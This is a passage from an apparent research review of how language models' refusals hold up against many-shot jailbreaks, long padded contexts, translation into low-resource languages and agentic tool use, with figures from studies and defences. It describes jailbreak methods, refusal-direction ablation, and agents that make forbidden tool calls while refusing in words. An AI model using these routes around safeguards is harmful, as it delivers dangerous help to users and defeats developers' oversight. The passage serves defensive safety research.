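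Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger α, meaning they learned faster from the examples, including harmful ones. Standard fine-tuning, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce α. It made a harmful response less likely at any given number of examples, but each further example still made one more likely. The researchers also trained models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. This training also raised the intercept but hardly changed α.

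### An offset that holds at only one length

Suppose two models both have K = 0 and C = 8, but α is 0.2 for the less capable one and 0.4 for the more capable one. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows the probability of the harmful response, which is e raised to the power −8n<sup>−α</sup>.

| Examples (n) | Less capable, α = 0.2 | More capable, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
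| 8 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 32 | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| 128 | 4.8% | 31.7% |

With one example in the prompt, the two models are equally likely to give the harmful response. The formula has no finite value at n = 0, so one example is the closest it comes to an ordinary benchmark prompt. At 128 examples, the more capable model is between six and seven times as likely to give the harmful response. Refusal training that offsets the effect of capability at one example therefore does not offset it at 128.

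A developer could try to restore the balance with more refusal training. If this training changes only C, the two models match when

C₂ / C₁ = n<sup>α₂ − α₁</sup>

The right side depends on n, so no single value of C₂ makes the two models match at every length. To match the weaker model at 128 examples, the stronger one needs a C of about 21, which makes its probability at one example less than one in a billion. With the same C, the probabilities at 1,024 examples still differ, at about 14 percent for the weaker model and 27 percent for the stronger one.

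The same amount of extra training also protects the stronger model less. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given probability by 2<sup>1/α</sup>, which is 32 for the weaker model and less than 6 for the stronger one.

These percentages measure the probability of one particular response, so they are not compliance rates. They also come from averaging logarithms, which gives a typical probability rather than the mean. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of one answer is close to the rate at which the model gives it. But any exact wording of a long reply is extremely improbable, even if the model is sure to comply, so only the trend is informative. The measure also does not show whether the harmful response would be accurate.

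Anil and colleagues also found an exception to the size trend in the same paper. They fitted a different formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, in which model size adds a separate term and the exponent is the same for every size. The formula fitted the results well on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). It did not fit the results of a test of whether models would endorse psychopathic statements, which is closer to the behaviour that refusal training targets. If harmful responses did follow this formula, the gap in log-probability between a small and a large model would be the same at every n, so an offset at one example could persist at 128.

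### Lower starting odds

Why would fine-tuning change the intercept and leave the exponent alone? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A model starts with a prior probability for each task it might be facing, and each example in the prompt shifts the odds towards the task that fits it best. In simplified form, the odds of a harmful pattern over a harmless one are

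odds after n examples = starting odds × r<sup>n</sup>

where r is how many times more probable each example is under the harmful pattern.

Suppose r is 2, so each example doubles the odds that the model follows the harmful pattern. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, ten examples bring them to about even. If refusal training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, it takes 20 examples. The training has made the starting odds a thousand times lower, but an attacker needs only ten more examples. A model that learns more from each example, with an r of 4, reaches about even odds after only ten examples, despite the training.

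Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. Meta's training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still raised it to nearly 1. They conclude that such training reduces the prior for harmful behaviour but doesn't make the behaviour harder to learn from examples.

Arora and colleagues also trained very small models on artificial data and then fine-tuned them to favour one pattern over four others. With supervised fine-tuning, larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. If a developer gives every model the same refusal training, the larger ones might therefore start with higher odds of harmful output and also learn faster from the prompt. However, a form of preference optimization affected more than the prior, so the result may depend on the training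 method. The Bayesian formula fitted the data from real models about as well as non-Bayesian formulas did, so they don't claim to have proved that language models learn this way.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that end in a proper response. They tested the model on three sets of harmful questions and one set of prompts that invite insults, with up to 48 in-context examples.

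Fine-tuning changed the slope as well as the intercept. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's slope was slightly positive, so further examples made the harmful response a little less likely. At the maximum number of examples, automated judges rated 3 to 4 percent of the original model's replies to the insult prompts as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the fine-tuned model. On the fourth set, the slope became shallower but stayed negative. The researchers extrapolated from it that the attack would start working at around 256 examples, which would require about four times the context length they used.

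They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to a more varied training set. Without that variety, the resistance did not generalize beyond the training data. This fits the idea of mismatched generalization, but it also means that the 2024 failure to reduce α was not inherent to fine-tuning.

On most measures, fine-tuning made the model little or no worse. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task that it could solve only through in-context learning, and its score on a conversation benchmark did not change significantly. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But when judges compared the two models' replies in long ordinary chats, they preferred the original in 53 percent of cases and the fine-tuned model in about 20 percent.

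In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend models by adding one fixed example of a refusal to the end of every prompt, without changing the weights. The table shows how often attacks on four models succeeded as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256.

| Model | Highest success rate, no defence | With the added refusal |
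|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | at most about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | at most about 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | at most about 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | at most about 3% |

In a separate test with 32 examples, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 10.2 to 4.5 percent on GPT-4o and from 10.5 to 4.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama model's average score on seven usefulness tests fell only from 33.9 to 33.6, whereas two defences based on further training lowered it to 31.3 and 32.1. On one test, one of those two also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 9 to 28 percent, while the added refusal left it almost unchanged.

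Chen and colleagues did not fit a power law, so their results don't separate slope from intercept. A success rate that stays under 5 percent from 32 to 256 examples could mean that the examples no longer have any effect, or that the intercept is so high that their effect would appear only with many more examples. Log-probabilities would distinguish the two, but developers of closed models often don't provide them.

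None of these studies retests the 2024 size trend on current models. Ackerman and Panickssery used one model of one size. Arora and colleagues tested seven models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which comes closest, but they analysed how well each formula fits and didn't compare learning speed across sizes. Chen and colleagues found lower success rates on the larger models. This doesn't clearly contradict the trend, because the models come from different developers with different refusal training, and a success rate at a few prompt lengths reflects the intercept as much as the exponent. The evidence that more capable models are more susceptible to many-shot prompts therefore comes mainly from one model family from 2023, and at least one later defence has flattened the curve on a small model.

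### Long prompts without harmful examples

A many-shot prompt is also long, and length alone could weaken refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a control condition that states each of 100 harmful requests outright and surrounds it with unrelated text from books. A reply counted as safe unless an automated judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the request, so the share of safe replies is closer to 1 − H than to a refusal rate.

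With no added text, all 15 models had a safe share of 100 percent. The average fell to 96 percent with 16,000 tokens of context and to 95 percent with 64,000. The table shows results for three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, with the lighter model first.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
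| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The short prompts show a complete floor effect, but the Gemini models differ on long ones. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled 45 of the 100 requests and Gemini 3 Pro fulfilled 4. The lighter model is more dangerous here, the reverse of the many-shot trend. The other two pairs still show no clear difference, since a gap of one answer in 100 could easily be chance.

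A model may also seem safe in a long context because it fails to find the request. Fu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b with harmless requests hidden in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 95 percent with no added text to 75 percent at 64,000 tokens, while the share of its responses to harmful requests that were safe fell only from 100 to 99 percent. If its refusals had weakened slightly over that range, its worsening retrieval could have hidden some of the change.

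Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured refusals and task performance separately. They gave four models harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but to about half its original level according to the detailed results. GPT-5's stayed high. DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly and then jumped as the prompt approached the longest input the model accepts.

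As GPT-4.1-nano refused more, its score on harmless versions of the tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 percent. Its compliance fell from about 95 to about 60 percent, or to 0.63 of its earlier level. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5, for the halved score on harmless tasks, gives 0.32, which is consistent with the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues found in its score on the harmful tasks. In proportional terms, refusal therefore accounts for less than half of the decline in harmful output, and lost ability accounts for the rest.

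As prompts grew longer, Grok 4 Fast's compliance at least tripled, but its capability fell, and at 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on the harmless tasks. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that long prompts make this model much more dangerous, when it could no longer complete the tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals in long contexts. If so, a rising refusal rate is not clear evidence of stronger suppression.

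Neither study varies capability while keeping refusal training the same. Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models from different families, and some may have had filters that the researchers couldn't switch off. Fu and colleagues' pairs are better matched, but two models from one developer can still differ in their post-training, as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models did.

Lower compliance could stop offsetting greater capability in long contexts even if length had no effect on refusal. In the earlier example, the weaker model has a compliance rate of 0.10 and competence of 0.40, and the stronger model has 0.05 and 0.80, so harmful output is 0.04 for both. If a long prompt halves the weaker model's competence but leaves the stronger model's unchanged, harmful output falls to 0.02 for the weaker model and stays at 0.04 for the stronger one, although both refuse as often as they do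 on the benchmark.

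## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training a language model. Developers seldom disclose what their models trained on, so researchers estimate the amount of text from public collections of web pages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of the Common Crawl archive. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, use another collection, which has 2,733 billion tokens of English, 24 billion of Hindi, 1 billion of Swahili and 0.09 billion of Igbo. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian but fewer language-technology resources.

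Translating a harmful request into such a language can change both terms of H = c × p. Refusal may weaken, because developers train it mainly in English, and compliance then rises. But the model may also fail to understand the request, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode Base64. If u is the share of requests that a model understands, then

H = u × c × p

where c and p now cover only the requests it understands. The formula assumes that a misunderstood request never leads to a usable harmful answer. In English, u is close to 1 for most models and makes no difference.

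Suppose the cancelling pair of models, which both have a harmful output rate of 0.04 in English, receive the same requests in Igbo. In this invented example, the less capable model understands 10 percent of the requests and the more capable one 70 percent, and their refusals work as well as in English. The harmful output rate is then 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.004 for the first model and 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.028 for the second, seven times as high. If refusal also weakens, so that both models attempt half of what they understand, the rates are 0.02 and 0.28.

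The less capable model looks safe in Igbo because it doesn't understand Igbo. Some newer benchmarks are designed to avoid counting this as safety. *AfriGuard* does not count a reply as safe if it avoids harm only by being incoherent or off topic. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak prompts in African languages, scores off-target replies separately from refusals and harmful answers. Models gave many more off-target replies in Igbo than in Chichewa, although both are in the benchmark's lowest resource tier.

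As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they bypassed GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content, even when users weren't trying to bypass the safeguards.

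### Refusal and comprehension in ten models

In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues reported an experiment that measures comprehension and harm separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that directly helps with the task. They translated the requests into six languages and left the pages in English. Declining to fetch the page is a separate kind of refusal, so the harm rates below cover only the answers that models gave after fetching it. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

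The researchers also asked each model to summarize the requests in English, without any tool. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2 percent of the English requests, but 48.4 percent in Haitian Creole, 44.0 percent in Swahili, 27.1 percent in Lao and 10.0 percent in Igbo. Their mean rate of harmful answers was 64.3 percent in English and 52.7 percent across those four languages.

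The table compares these models with two open-weight models of 27 and 31 billion parameters and four closed models. "Lower-resource" is the average of the four languages. The last three columns are shares of the answers. Nawal and colleagues estimated the last two columns from an automated audit of the non-harmful answers. The small remainder was borderline.

| Models | Requests | Goals understood | Harmful | Refused | Unusable |
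|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–14B | English | 99.0% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| 3–14B | Lower-resource | 32.0% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| 27–31B | English | 99.7% | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| 27–31B | Lower-resource | 78.7% | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| Closed | English | 99.8% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Closed | Lower-resource | 87.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as an attempt, these figures give rough values for c and p. The small models became less harmful because they lost competence. Their compliance hardly changes, from 74 to 76 percent, but the harmful share of their attempts falls from 87 to 69 percent. The closed models and the 27–31B models became more harmful because they refused less. Compliance rises from 52 to 68 percent in the closed models and from 68 to 75 percent in the 27–31B models, while the harmful share of attempts stays near 90 percent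 and at 83 percent, respectively.

Refusals made up most of the larger and closed models' non-harmful answers in every language, at 55 to 81 percent for the 27–31B models and 66 to 92 percent for the closed ones. For the small models, the share fell from 70 percent in English to between 23 and 61 percent in the other six languages.

Matching the comprehension results to the harm scores request by request shows that misunderstanding explains only part of the decline in the small models' harm rate in the four lower-resource languages. Across all requests, the rate fell by at least 10 points from English to translation, both on requests the models understood and on those they didn't. Without the 80 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, it stayed about level on requests they understood (68 percent in English and 71 percent in translation) and fell from 64 to 54 percent on those they didn't.

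These models also gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests they had failed to summarize. The fetched page already contained harmful instructions, which a model could repeat without fully understanding the request. A model can therefore misunderstand a request in this test and still answer it harmfully, and the test requires less skill than a request with no page attached.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that changing the language also changes which requests a model understands, so a comparison restricted to understood requests covers a different population of requests. If a small model understands only the plainest tenth of a set of Igbo requests, its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the rest.

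The judge may also be less accurate in low-resource languages. When Nawal and colleagues translated a sample of Igbo answers into English and had GPT-4o score them again, the harmful share rose from 47 to 57 percent. This problem affects the small models less because they answered 71 percent of the Igbo and Swahili requests in English. The closed models answered only 22 percent of those requests in English, so the increase in their harmful answers may be larger than the table shows.

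Another of their experiments changed only the language in which the model had to answer. The requests stayed in English, so comprehension of them could not vary. The closed models' harm rate was 12.3 points higher when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi than in English. In Igbo and Swahili it was only 1.4 points higher, which could be due to chance. The language of the answer can therefore weaken refusal on its own, but the clear evidence comes from Chinese and Hindi, the two better-resourced languages.

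### Models that refuse less in English

Refusal doesn't always weaken outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models. Many of these configurations were the same model with different settings for how randomly it picks words. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Many GPT models showed the more familiar pattern, failing most in Swahili or Javanese.

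Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in Bengali and similar languages because it had misunderstood the prompts. A second model classified 2.2 percent of Grok's safe responses as incomprehension, and correcting for these changed the failure rate by less than one percentage point. Translation into a low-resource language can therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on the developer. The count of 22 configurations with this reversal overstates how common it is, since most of them belong to a single family.

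### What the activations reveal

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili might have failed to detect the harm, or might have detected it but not refused. Several research groups have tried to distinguish these cases by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9 percent in high-resource languages to 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. Qwen's fell to 28.8 percent and Gemma's only to 70.3 percent. These figures measure only refusal, so a garbled reply counts as a failure to refuse even if it is unusable.

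To find a harmfulness direction, the researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts from the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. A new prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activations onto this direction. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in high-resource ones, and fewer of them reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals.

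Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained a classifier on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to nine other languages. It separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless instructions almost perfectly in all nine. They then used harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process.

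| Language | AUC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUC, harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were similar in quality, yet the drop was at least five times as large in Telugu as in the other two. Scarce training data may be only part of the cause. Qwen2.5-7B also splits Telugu text into about eight tokens for each English word, and Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of this splitting from that of scarce data with only nine languages. Blatantly harmful requests seem to leave a readable trace in low-resource languages, but it may come partly from their wording.

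Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the strength of the signal instead of how well it sorts prompts. Let r<sub>en</sub> be the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and let r<sub>L</sub> be the same difference in language L. The share of the English signal that language L retains is

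(r<sub>L</sub> · r<sub>en</sub>) / (r<sub>en</sub> · r<sub>en</sub>)

A share of 100 percent would mean that harmful prompts in L shift the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. The researchers tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. The share was below 10 percent in nearly every pairing of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent.

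A weak signal can still separate harmful from harmless prompts well, because AUC depends on the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. Harmful and harmless Swahili prompts might lie only a quarter as far apart as English ones and still hardly overlap. A classifier with a threshold set for Swahili could then separate them, even if the harmful ones never reached the level at which the model refuses. This would fit the lower scores Aziz and colleagues found, although the two studies also used different prompts.

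### One refusal direction or several

Researchers also disagree about whether the same direction in a model's activations controls refusal in all languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing the English refusal direction also stops a model from refusing in 13 other languages. Only one of those, Yoruba, is clearly low-resource, as Ivanova (2026) notes in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*. She repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

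| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The English direction affects refusal in all four languages, though adding it restores only some of the refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Not every other language's direction affects refusal in English. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance with English requests to 93 percent, but removing the Tajik one raised it only to 33 percent, and removing the Bashkir one left it at 6 percent.

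Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English signal in layers after the one she used for these tests. Measuring a single layer can therefore miss a signal that is present in others. This limitation also applies to the shares that Oppong and colleagues report, which come from layer 16.

All these activation studies used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none compared sizes within a family. They help explain why refusal weakens in some languages, but they don't show whether greater capability makes the problem better or worse.

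### Does harmful output rise with capability within one family?

If refusal training hides the effect of capability in English but not elsewhere, harmful output within one model family should rise with model size in low-resource languages and stay flat in English. No published comparison of model sizes seems to settle this. The closest is Nawal and colleagues' test of three Qwen-2.5 models. The last column below shows the share of all requests that led each model to fetch the page and then answer harmfully, calculated by multiplying the model's fetch rate by the harmful share of its answers.

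| Requests | Goals understood (3B, 14B) | Harmful share of answers (3B, 7B, 14B) | Harmful share of all requests (3B, 7B, 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100%, 100% | 77%, 78%, 77% | 55%, 54%, 31% |
| Swahili | 8%, 42% | 59%, 63%, 78% | 56%, 62%, 53% |
| Haitian Creole | 30%, 66% | 49%, 71%, 69% | 47%, 71%, 57% |
| Lao | 9%, 68% | 50%, 54%, 57% | 47%, 54%, 44% |
| Igbo | 4%, 9% | 56%, 59%, 55% | 54%, 56%, 43% |

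The harmful share of answers mostly fits the hypothesis. Between the 3B and 14B models, it barely changes in English or in Igbo, which even the 14B model hardly understands. It rises by about 20 points in Swahili and Haitian Creole, which the 14B model understands far better than the 3B model does. Lao fits less well, because the harmful share rises by only 7 points even though comprehension improves most there.

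When all requests are counted, harmful output falls by almost half in English between the 3B and 14B models and stays about level in Swahili. On the first count, it was flat in English and rose in Swahili. The results differ because the 14B model fetched the page for only 40 percent of the English requests, compared with 72 percent for the 3B model. On both counts, the change from the smaller model to the larger one is less favourable in Swahili than in English.

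The flat English line is also poor evidence of cancellation. About 77 percent of the answers were harmful at every model size, so refusal was preventing little harmful output once a model had fetched the page. Extra skill may not have mattered much, since the page supplied the instructions. Nawal and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training, and they did not report comprehension for the 7B model.

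In the same study, the larger of two Llama models also gave a higher share of harmful answers. The share rose from 40 percent at 3B to 63 percent at 8B in English, and from 11 to 74 percent in Swahili. But the models come from different releases, and the researchers could score fewer than half of the answers in each case.

The pattern appears to differ in vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared several generations and sizes of Qwen models, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Overall, attacks succeeded less often on the larger and newer models, and the improvement was greater in high-resource languages. If harmful output fell in every language but fell less outside English, that would mean refusal more than offsets the effect of capability in all of them, but by a smaller margin outside English. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model gave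 a seemingly safe reply in Arabic because it had missed the malicious intent, so part of the difference between languages may again reflect comprehension.

Larger models may also refuse more reliably in these languages if they get better at recognizing harm in them. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), larger models were considerably better at applying written safety policies to text in African languages, although error rates ranged from 24 percent in Swahili to 44 percent in Nyanja. However, judging whether a text breaks a policy is a different task from refusing a request.

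## Tool use and agentic tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and supplies its inputs, which ordinary software then carries out. Unlike a recipe for a poison, which someone has to follow before it does damage, a call that sends money or deletes files does damage as soon as it runs, even if the model refuses in its next sentence.

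Most tasks take several calls, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a task has m steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, its competence is

p = s<sup>m</sup>

As an invented example, suppose a less capable model has a 0.80 chance of completing each step of a task, and a more capable model has a 0.95 chance. On a one-step task, the more capable model is about 1.2 times as likely to succeed. On a ten-step task, the success rates are 0.11 and 0.60, so it is between five and six times as likely. To keep harmful output constant, compliance would have to fall by 16 percent on the one-step task and by 82 percent on the ten-step task. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the steps aren't independent, but long tasks still magnify differences in skill.

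Extra steps also give a model more chances to refuse, but models seem to rarely use them. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) recorded the step at which agents operating a desktop computer first refused. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, whether or not the instructions were openly malicious.

### The same request in chat and with tools

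In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested whether refusal carries over from words to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came in three matched versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with five tools, and a message to the same model with added jailbreak-style pressure. To score the tool calls, they defined 20 forbidden actions, fixed rules about a call's inputs. One rule flags an approval field the model has filled with "skip_approval".

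Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool run is unsafe:

conditioned divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Rarely refusing in chat can't raise a model's figure, because this figure excludes requests the model answered in chat. The table gives results under standard prompting for 384 harmful requests per model. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the model made an unsafe call on requests it had not refused in chat.

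| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals in chat carried over only partly to tool use. Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests, but Qwen's rates were close, at 52 and 62 percent. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model might also answer a reworded version of the same request in chat. Added pressure raised the rate of unsafe calls to 66 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. A system prompt with explicit safety instructions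 lowered the rate for every model, to 3 percent for Gemma but only to 39 percent for Qwen.

Command R has the lowest divergence because it is reluctant or unable to use tools, rather than because it chooses its actions carefully. It called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 percent of the benign requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

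Divergence did not track model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama diverged less than half as often as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. However, the five models came from five families, so differences in training could easily hide a size trend.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, activation along the refusal direction was lower when the model had tools than when it was chatting, and in all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. They then replaced this activation in each tool run with its value from the matched chat. This stopped 13 percent of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20 percent in Mistral, 24 percent in Qwen, 34 percent in Command R and 90 percent in Gemma, so lower activation doesn't fully explain them. When the change stopped an unsafe call, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one, and 80 to 96 percent of the calls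 the models still made were unsafe.

The Gemma figure is based on about 40 unsafe calls. What the direction represents is also somewhat uncertain, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat, not less. A weakened refusal signal therefore seems to explain part of the failure, and how much it explains depends on the model.

### What changes when tools appear

The prompts in that experiment mentioned tools whenever the model had them, so the wording and the tools changed together. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating their effects. They gave eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and changed only the instructions and tools around each request.

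A system prompt that encouraged tool use hardly affected refusal when no tools were provided. When tools were visible but the models were told to reply in conversation, refusal fell by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the models were told to carry out the request, refusal was 16 to 84 points lower than in plain chat. A classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones using the models' activations, but with tools the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused.

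A model can refuse in words and still attempt a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and four other recent models in six regulated fields, collecting 17,420 usable results. Even with a safety-focused system prompt, they found 219 runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply, with at least one from every model. This count differs from conditioned divergence, which compares separate runs in chat and with tools. A dangerous model can also have a count of zero if it never refuses in words.

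Cartagena and Teixeira scored the calls a model attempted, using mock tools that return all their data whatever the query, so their measure is close to compliance and reflects little of the model's competence. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected, so a given model doesn't have a single level of compliance when using tools.

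Tools can weaken refusal even when they don't affect the outside world. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about images, such as how to pickpocket the person in a photograph, with and without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. On average over three benchmarks, the models failed to refuse 32 percent of the questions without tools and 38 percent with them. The increase ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

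Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results bury the original request. Among questions a model had refused when it had no tools, the failure rate was close to zero when it called no tool and rose with the number of calls. That pattern is weak evidence, because a model that has decided to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools. Repeating the question and image just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6 percent on average. The content of the results seems to matter less. The failure rate was 34.2 percent with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0 percent with a real one.

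### When refusal training carries over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether refusal in words and refusal to act are related by checking whether training on written refusals affects tool calls. They used the set-up from their language experiments, in which a harmful request comes with the address of a helpful web page. They trained seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

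After training, three models fetched the page much less often for new harmful requests. The rate fell by 61.5 points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, while all three still fetched pages for at least 94.9 percent of benign requests. Results for the other four models were unclear. Llama-3.2-3B also fetched pages for fewer harmful requests, but its benign rate fell to 80.7 percent. Two models stopped fetching pages even for benign requests, and one began repeating tool-call tokens. The researchers trained each model once, using a single recipe, so they treat the result as a pilot.

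Before this training, 33.6 percent of the models' calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. A model could also decline to fetch the page and then do harm anyway. To capture this, Nawal and colleagues split harmful output into two parts:

H = P(call) × P(harm given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm given no call)

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2 percent of them, mostly from memory. A test that scored only answers given after a tool call would miss nearly all of this model's harmful answers.

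### Attempts and completed harm

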